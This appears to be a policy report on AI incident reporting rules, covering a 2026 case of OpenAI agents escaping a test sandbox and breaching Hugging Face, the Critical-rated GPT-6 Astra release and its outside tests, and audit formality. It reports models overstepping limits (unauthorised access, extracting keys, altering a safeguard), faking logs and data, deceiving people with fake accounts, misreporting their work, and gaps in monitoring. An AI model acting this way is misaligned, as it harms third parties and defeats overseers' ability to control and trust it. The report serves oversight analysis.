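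California requires a first report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to send a fuller one. Under the EU Code, by contrast, a signatory sends the basic facts first, then an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution, by which point officials should have a root cause analysis. For high-risk systems, the AI Act also lets a provider send an incomplete first report and finish it later.

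Reports to California's Office of Emergency Services are confidential. According to CalMatters (2025), nobody can obtain them through a public-records request, and even the governor and legislators may receive versions that omit what companies regard as trade secrets. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Members of the public can also file reports, through a mechanism the California Legislature required.

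Keeping incident reports confidential may make developers more candid and keep attackers from learning about unrepaired weaknesses. But it also prevents other developers, and the organisation that a model attacked, from learning from the reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, while no comparable rule requires AI developers to tell the public about containment failures.

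### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and put them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

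The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from later news reports.

| Date in 2026 | Inside OpenAI | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | Nothing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the evaluation continue | Nothing |
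| 5 July | The security team opens an incident after an outage, makes repairs and lets the tests resume | Nothing |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face without OpenAI noticing | Hugging Face detects an intruder |
| 16 July | OpenAI has not yet made the connection | Hugging Face announces a breach by an unknown attacker |
| 19–20 July | An alert starts an investigation, which links the agents to the breach | Nothing |
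| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| 28 July | The review continues | OpenAI mentions "a small number" of cases in which models used other people's accounts |
| 26 August | OpenAI finishes its technical report | The public learns of the signs in May and June |
| 16 November | OpenAI faces a lawsuit from the state | Bonta alleges more than 80 losses of control |

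OpenAI disclosed this publicly a day after it made the connection, well within the 15 days California normally allows for a report. But that was eight weeks after its staff first saw a model reach the internet. The company said the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

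Accounts differ on who made the connection. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, writes that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI, in its August account, credits its own investigation. The difference could matter under the EU Code, where the reporting period starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

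The *New York Times* investigation found that, months earlier, executives had put the release schedule ahead of two employees' emailed warnings about poor monitoring. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. OpenAI replied that it takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

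The emails show that the problem had reached people with the power to slow the tests, though they do not prove that the executives foresaw this particular break-in. Under an incident law with a low enough reporting threshold, officials might have received a similar warning in late May, when they could still have asked what OpenAI was doing about the problem.

OpenAI's account of the damage also grew. In its first post, OpenAI (2026) described one incident and said that it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. In September, Reuters reported that outside researchers had found OpenAI's agents hijacking Hugging Face accounts and probing the site as early as May (CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, 2026). By November, according to Xinhua, OpenAI had acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost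 control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of that growth is normal, since investigators find more as they go on. That is a weaker explanation for the gap between the two totals, because OpenAI knew about the undisclosed incidents when it gave investigators the larger number.

METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the same day as OpenAI's. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. These limits excluded the late-May sighting and the decision to carry on after the June alert. Only OpenAI has given a detailed account of its decisions.

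### Did OpenAI notify any authority?

No public record shows that OpenAI filed a formal incident report under SB 53 or the EU Code. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the spokesperson did not identify them. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already gone to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible.

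California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the hack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so three of the law's four reportable events clearly did not apply.

It is harder to decide whether the deception clause applies. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. KQED says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill. OpenAI could still argue that the faked logs did not show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe as the law defines it. Snow gave his opinion 16 days before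 the evidence about the logs came out, so he may not have considered it.

If the clause applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. If the late-May sighting counted as discovery, the deadline passed in June, before the break-in.

A later case may fit the clause better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. Outsiders cannot find out whether OpenAI filed an incident report, because California keeps those reports secret.

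In Europe, whether an incident must be reported depends on which model was involved. Constantin notes that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the internal prototype that caused most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, copying private test data from Hugging Face. OpenAI, which had signed the Code, released Sol publicly on 9 July, before the break-in. If Sol was on the EU market and its part in the attack amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had to send the AI Office a first report by 25 July.

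### The lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. The suit relies on California's computer crime law and on a statute, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The statute refers to harm "to the plaintiff", but the agents attacked Hugging Face, not the nonprofit, so OpenAI may challenge the group's right to sue.

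Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI the next day and sued on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices, violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also alleges that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. He wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

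The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI's nonprofit and company would owe $200,000 each. The total would be far higher if the court counted each user OpenAI misled as a violation. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the claims Xinhua lists do not include a breach of it. This is consistent with Snow's view that OpenAI had nothing to report.

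Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Bonta's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, his experience is a practical argument for mandatory reports, because officials who have to request information after an incident need to know what to request.

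### Anthropic, Meta and a British government test

Other developers had similar failures in 2026. Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed that its AI had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered neither company's cases.

Evaluations are excluded because a developer that deliberately tests for escapes should not have to report each one as an emergency. The exclusion makes less sense when a model goes beyond what the tester asked, because the test has then revealed an unplanned failure. In an earlier Anthropic test, in April, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then also found a way to reach the wider internet, according to KQED.

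In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The institute reported in October that the model had attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. It found that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute knew about the incident because it was running the test, but SB 53 puts the duty to report on the developer, which may need the tester to tell it what happened.

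| Incident | California's definition, and New York's from 2027 | EU Code of Practice | EU AI Act's four harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | No, according to the state; arguable under the deception clause | Probably for GPT-5.6 Sol; doubtful for the prototype | Doubtful, unless the harm to property or rights was serious |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | No, according to Mission Local | Possibly, if the breaches were serious and the models were on the EU market | Doubtful, for the same reason |
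| Meta's models | No, according to Mission Local | Does not apply, because Meta did not sign | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| UK government test of Claude Mythos 5 | Probably not; the deceived person was an outsider, not the developer | Doubtful, since no harm resulted | No |

The European system is weaker for companies that refuse to sign the code of practice, as Meta did. Signatories promise to report a serious cyberattack by their model within five days. Meta has only the AI Act's general duty to report serious incidents, which sets no fixed deadline, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cyberattacks.

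Neither Anthropic nor Meta is known to have filed a formal report on these incidents, though some may have been reported privately to an authority. Outsiders know too little about the harm at each organisation to judge how serious the breaches were.

### What officials have done with incident reports

No authority has publicly announced a penalty for a missing or late AI incident report under any of these laws. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She added that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when legislators passed it.

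Most official action has instead followed public disclosures. Bonta opened his investigation after OpenAI and the press had described the break-in. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success. The White House task force demanded incident reports in October but has not published a definition of an incident, a deadline or a penalty.

The Office of Emergency Services defends the high threshold, telling Mission Local that legislators never meant the law to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is reasonable, since most such incidents have nothing to do with a model's behaviour, but it is less convincing when hundreds of a developer's own agents attack another company. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have since called for strengthening SB 53.

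Legislators could keep the threshold for urgent reports and add a slower one for near misses. For example, a developer might have 30 days to report any case where a model under test gained unauthorised access to a third party's systems, whether or not anyone was hurt. That rule would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the three organisations Anthropic's models entered. It would not have covered Mythos's planned escape in April unless the model also broke into a third party's system. Without such a change, the state's first yearly summary in 2027 could omit all the break-ins that led to the hearing, the subpoena and the lawsuits.

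## What happened when a model was first rated Critical?

While OpenAI was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, it was also testing Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved. On the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) made this public the next day. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, so it is the first chance to see how board approval, external audit and notification work at that level.

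### From warning to release in 27 days

OpenAI paused work for two separate reasons. After the break-in, it suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, including some of Astra's training, while it secured its research systems. It then paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules, because the model might be rated Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many Astra jobs were still on hold.

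| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical; paused work that did not meet the new rules |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold; said it was rewriting its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra in phases |
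| 9 September | Added a warning to its published test results that an absence of failures does not establish reliability |
| Week of 21 September | Paused training of its most advanced models again |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned |

The new rules required stronger isolation for any job that ran code written by a model, encryption of Astra's weights, and automatic monitoring whenever Astra used tools. If the monitoring found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. Astra models also had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as coding agents.

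OpenAI limited the release as well. Businesses got the model first, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026). Only a small group of testers could initially use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with vetted defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates an attack) under its ordinary settings, and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The model therefore has the same dangerous ability in both versions, and the public's safety depends on the refusals, the filters and the vetting of users.

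### What the framework required

OpenAI's framework has one specific instruction for a model with Critical cyber capability: "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An appendix gives examples of suitable safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the April 2025 version, had pointed out this gap. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the document two weeks before Astra's release. Axios reported that most of the text dated to 2023.

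Whether OpenAI followed its own instruction depends on what counts as specifying a standard. If the list of controls it announced on 7 August was enough, OpenAI could continue any work that met those controls, and it did. If the standard had to be part of the framework, OpenAI kept developing Astra for weeks without one. The company has not said which interpretation it used.

The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as for release. For release, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the same test that applies to a High model. The framework sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk and does not forbid releasing a Critical model.

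### The evidence for the rating

The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. They asked it to break into a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system. Astra compromised the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. It broke into the operating system's core within 12 hours. In both cases it found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI reported to the software's maintainers.

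Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and two successes in its own laboratory are weak evidence that Astra met it. OpenAI therefore seems to have chosen the more cautious rating, Critical, when the evidence would have let it argue for High, even though Critical brought delays and extra costs.

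The rating was less clear-cut in biology, where OpenAI rated Astra High. The company had retired two of its three tests for Critical biological capability and introduced three new ones, with provisional thresholds based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra stayed below all the new thresholds. It would also have stayed far below the old ones: it scored 0% on a protein-binding test with a threshold of 30%, and 11% on a DNA design test with a threshold of 90%. The change of tests therefore did not alter the rating, but it shows how much freedom the company has to choose both the tests and the thresholds.

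### Who approved the release?

According to the one sentence in the system card that describes the decision, an internal Safeguards Report informed "our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The card does not specify whether Sam Altman or a delegate decided, whether any member of the advisory group disagreed, whether the group set conditions, or how much residual risk the decision-maker accepted.

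A fuller record should exist inside the company, because OpenAI's framework requires staff to document the advisory group's decision and reasoning. The framework also allows employees to request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. OpenAI could publish that summary with the security details removed.

The role of the board's Safety and Security Committee is much harder to establish. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the committee, nor does the system card's account of the decision. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, makes seven points about the model's safety but does not name anyone who approved it.

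The committee may well have reviewed Astra, given Kolter's testimony about its "final review" of models and its approval right under the agreement with California. But outsiders cannot tell whether it voted to approve this release, asked for a delay or only received a briefing. If directors approved the first Critical model, OpenAI could have said so without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

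### What outside testers found

OpenAI brought in several outside organisations before the release. It published their main results in its own system card, including some that were unfavourable.

| Tester | Access | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Simulated environments; the model's raw reasoning | Not stated | Attacks on outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, falling to 2 of 500 with clearer rules |
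| Apollo Research | A near-final version | Three days, two of them with high-volume access and visible reasoning | False data in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Irregular | Isolated test systems without public internet access | Not stated | 86 of 226 challenges solved; none on a fully hardened target |
| SecureBio | Pre-release versions, including one that does not refuse harmful requests | Not stated | The safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused |
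| Gray Swan, which tests AI systems' resistance to attack | A version with safeguards on | Not stated | Hidden instructions took control within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Four unnamed security testing firms | Feedback on which safeguard had blocked an attempt | Not stated | No way past the safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |

The UK institute's test is the most worrying of these. The institute gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise. After earlier attempts had failed, internet access appeared to be switched on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra tried to reach, so it could not harm anyone. In 12% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and created fake identities to deceive the developers. When the institute ruled out internet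 access more explicitly in the instructions, the rate fell to 0.4%.

Clear instructions made the behaviour about 30 times less common, which helps careful customers more than those who do not foresee the problem. Astra often sought permission before acting. In 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies, and in some of these its reasoning identified the replies as automated.

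The institute could not tell how far Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation had influenced its behaviour. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed the targets were fake, the result would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But other companies' models have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before attacking them, so the suspicion is not reassuring by itself. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card. In a separate test, the institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted, though it warned that its tests covered a narrow range of behaviour.

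Apollo looked for deception and sabotage in six artificial settings. In one, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs and sometimes repeated the false claims when a person asked about them. When the instructions explained that inaccurate data would cause harm, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. This looks like a very large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 36%.

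Apollo was much less confident. In its tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned. A director who saw only the improvement from 36% to 0.17% would have drawn a very different conclusion from the same test.

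These were evaluations of a model and its safeguards, not an audit of OpenAI. Apollo's three days were also much shorter than the weeks or months that Brundage and colleagues expect for even the lowest level of audit. OpenAI's public account names no outsider who confirmed the company's claims that staff had paused the work they were supposed to pause and that the new monitoring covered every internal use of Astra.

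### Which governments knew?

On 7 August, OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" to test Astra's capabilities. The system card identifies only one government body among the testers, Britain's AI Security Institute, and its account of the cyber tests names no American agency. OpenAI does not attribute the institute's access to any legal duty.

US agencies may still have tested the model privately. A full 30 days of access under the voluntary federal review starting on 7 August would have ended on 6 September, three days after the release. If officials did review Astra, they must have started before the public warning or had less than 30 days. OpenAI has not said which, if either, happened.

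OpenAI had other reporting duties regardless of what it chose to tell security agencies. Releasing the model required it to submit a Model Report to the EU's AI Office and provide a transparency report in California, where a system card can meet the requirement. It also had to send California regular summaries on internal use. The system card is public, but the European report and the Californian summaries are not, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed them on time or what they contained.

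None of these filing duties depends on a Critical rating, because the label is OpenAI's own. The company could have reached the same conclusion on 6 August and told nobody outside the company until a release or a periodic filing was due. It deserves credit for announcing the problem publicly within a day, but a regulator that received a notice could have asked for the test results and questioned the decision to continue some of the work.

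### Did the safeguards justify release?

OpenAI argued that it needed to control both misuse of Astra by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. To reduce misuse, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often, added automatic filters, and restricted the most advanced cyber functions. Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests in a set of prompts that attackers had designed to get past refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test did not include the filters that protect the public version.

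OpenAI relied mainly on better alignment to prevent unauthorised actions. It tested the models in a scenario modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, giving each one very hard hacking tasks and an easier but forbidden way to get the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, although it solved the assigned task only 1.3% of the time. OpenAI built this test after the break-in and says it did not train Astra on imitations of it.

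A simulation closer to ordinary work gave a less dramatic result. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and used a monitor to flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra's rate of 0.063% sounds negligible, but over a million similar tasks it would mean about 630 serious flags:

1,000,000 × 34 / 54,218 ≈ 627.

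The OpenAI card's examples include Astra extracting a secret key to read Slack messages and changing a safeguard so it could deploy unreviewed code. The simulation used OpenAI's internal work, so the rate among customers could be higher or lower.

OpenAI also argued that defenders can use Astra to find and repair flaws before criminals find them, and that a model kept inside the company protects nobody else's software. This argument supports giving Astra to vetted security teams more strongly than it supports a general release, because ordinary customers get a version that refuses most of the relevant work.

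OpenAI acknowledged gaps in outside monitoring. The system that looks for unauthorised actions runs alongside the model instead of approving each step, so harm can occur before the system intervenes. It does not cover one of OpenAI's older programming interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. In some other uses, it can raise an alert but cannot pause the task automatically.

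Critics object less to any single safeguard than to OpenAI judging the safeguards itself. The company wrote the Critical threshold, chose most of the tests, designed the safeguards during August and decided by 1 September that they were sufficient. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who had asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing Astra, wrote in a post on 29 September that he was still waiting for answers to key questions. He argued that without mandatory safety and testing standards, "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". His post is reproduced in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026), a thread on the news forum Drudge Retort.

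The public evidence supports his complaint about the process more than it supports a claim that the release was reckless. Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on most of the alignment and misuse tests that OpenAI published, and the outside firms' results broadly agree. But that doesn't show that a model that is far better at hacking is safe enough. The risk depends on both how often safeguards fail and how much damage each failure allows, and Astra can do much more damage in a single failure. To judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, outsiders would need OpenAI's estimate of the residual risk and the limit it applied, and OpenAI has published neither.

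### The model OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor whose October release OpenAI cancelled, was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, during internal testing researchers raised the concerns about deception and overstepping. The model was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it acted without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

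Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before the decision, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. The day after the decision, its president was due at the White House for the event at which the six companies signed the accord. These pressures may have made a cancellation easier to accept, but the reported reason was the researchers' findings.

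OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August because of the model's capabilities. In September, it canceled GPT-6.1 over the model's behavior, a problem for which the framework has no High or Critical rating. Neither account attributes the decision to an outside auditor, a regulator or the board committee. The cancellation is good evidence that internal researchers can stop a commercially valuable release when their results are bad enough and executives listen.

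In both cases, the company publicly explained its decision by comparing the new model with the one before it. It released Astra, which was better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, and cancelled GPT-6.1, which was worse behaved than Astra in two respects. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, spoke of "an extremely high bar", but the company has not published a fixed level of deception or unauthorised action that would stop a release. On 29 September, the day after confirming the cancellation, it added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

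## Why do such controls turn into formality?

OpenAI decided for itself that Astra's safeguards were good enough, and outsiders cannot tell whether its board committee, its testers or any government could have stopped the release. A control is a formality if people carry it out and document it but it could not have changed the decision. AI developers have worked under these controls too briefly to show how a control becomes a formality, but hiring software, online platforms, accounting, aviation and privacy law have longer records.

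### The company decides whether the rule applies

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly independent "bias audit" of certain software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants that it uses the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and racial or ethnic group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and still comply.

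The law covers software that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same product but reverses the weights does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and nobody has to approve that decision.

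For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers could not conclude that employers with no posted audit had broken the law, because some may not use such software and others may have decided that theirs is exempt. They called this situation "null compliance".

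A longer search had a similar result. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) found 116 audits published by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures does not measure evasion. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no public register of audits.

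The published results were also suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients had a financial reason to withhold the results, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio on a public website could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case.

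Missing data can also hide a bad ratio. In an invented example, software advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. It also rejects 20 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the selection rate for women would be 42 / 120 = 0.35 and the ratio would fall to 0.7. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often make this difference in the real audits.

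In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible for the law. The department found one problem in its review of 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither review covered employers that had decided the law did not apply to them.

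The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but it declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to study why so few people complain. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, it said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Most test calls were misdirected, however, so the department was unlikely to see such evidence. It has since gained money, staff and a more aggressive commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

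Connecticut's legislators drew on the New York law but left out its main control. From October 2027, employers in Connecticut must tell people about automated hiring tools but do not have to commission bias audits (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*).

### Vague criteria and a negotiated scope

The EU's Digital Services Act is clearer about who needs an audit. Once the European Commission designates a platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gives an opinion on the company's compliance with each legal obligation and overall. Each opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative.

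The overall opinions in Digital Services Act audits are a poor measure of how well a company complies. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that auditors gave negative overall opinions to 84% of services in the first round and 83% in the second. For individual obligations, the negative share was only 11%, and it fell to 6%. In the second round, the social network X received a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open, although the auditor gave no negative opinion on any single obligation. KPMG carries out some of these audits itself. Compact's *From regulation to reality* gives a higher share for the first round, counting 18 of the 19 reports as negative, but includes qualified opinions in that total.

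Auditors found more faults where the law was specific. For example, platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of the audit reports contained a negative opinion on that duty.

Other duties are much vaguer. Platforms must identify and reduce "systemic risks" to matters such as fundamental rights, public health and civic debate, without settled benchmarks for doing so. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether the company had documented a process. For example, a platform must assess the risks before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They would have had to decide what "critical"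 meant before they could rule that a particular launch had needed an assessment. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also found that platforms had defined some benchmarks themselves.

For four of the 19 services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok), auditors disclaimed an opinion on systemic-risk duties because the Commission, which doubted the services' compliance, was already investigating. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had recommended this, arguing that officials might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

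X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored that advice and was the only auditor to give negative opinions on systemic risk. In one instance, X claimed to have assessed the risks of its data use but could not produce the assessment. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the open investigation, and then hired another firm, BDO. BDO followed the industry group's advice and reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation, so its audit gave no opinion where FTI's had been unfavourable. Changing auditors is legal, and other EU audit rules require it periodically.

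By December 2025, the Commission had not addressed whether auditors may withhold opinions in this way. That month it fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, relying on its own legal findings. The fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% may reflect better compliance, more lenient auditing or both.

### The auditor depends on the client

An auditor who knows that a client can leave may soften a report even if the client makes no threat. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, such as consulting.

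Enron kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them to partnerships, some of which its own finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had advised on several of these deals and billed $5.7 million for that advice, according to a 2002 investigation by a committee of Enron's board. Andersen was therefore auditing deals it had been paid to help with.

In February 2001, Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep it. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen removed Carl Bass, an internal accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's methods, from the account. In November, Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by $586 million, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy.

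A limit on the share of fees from one client would not have caught this. Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, far below the usual limits of 10% or 15%. The pressure was on the Houston office and the partner in charge, for whom Enron was the most important client. An AI team inside a very large consulting firm could face the same pressure.

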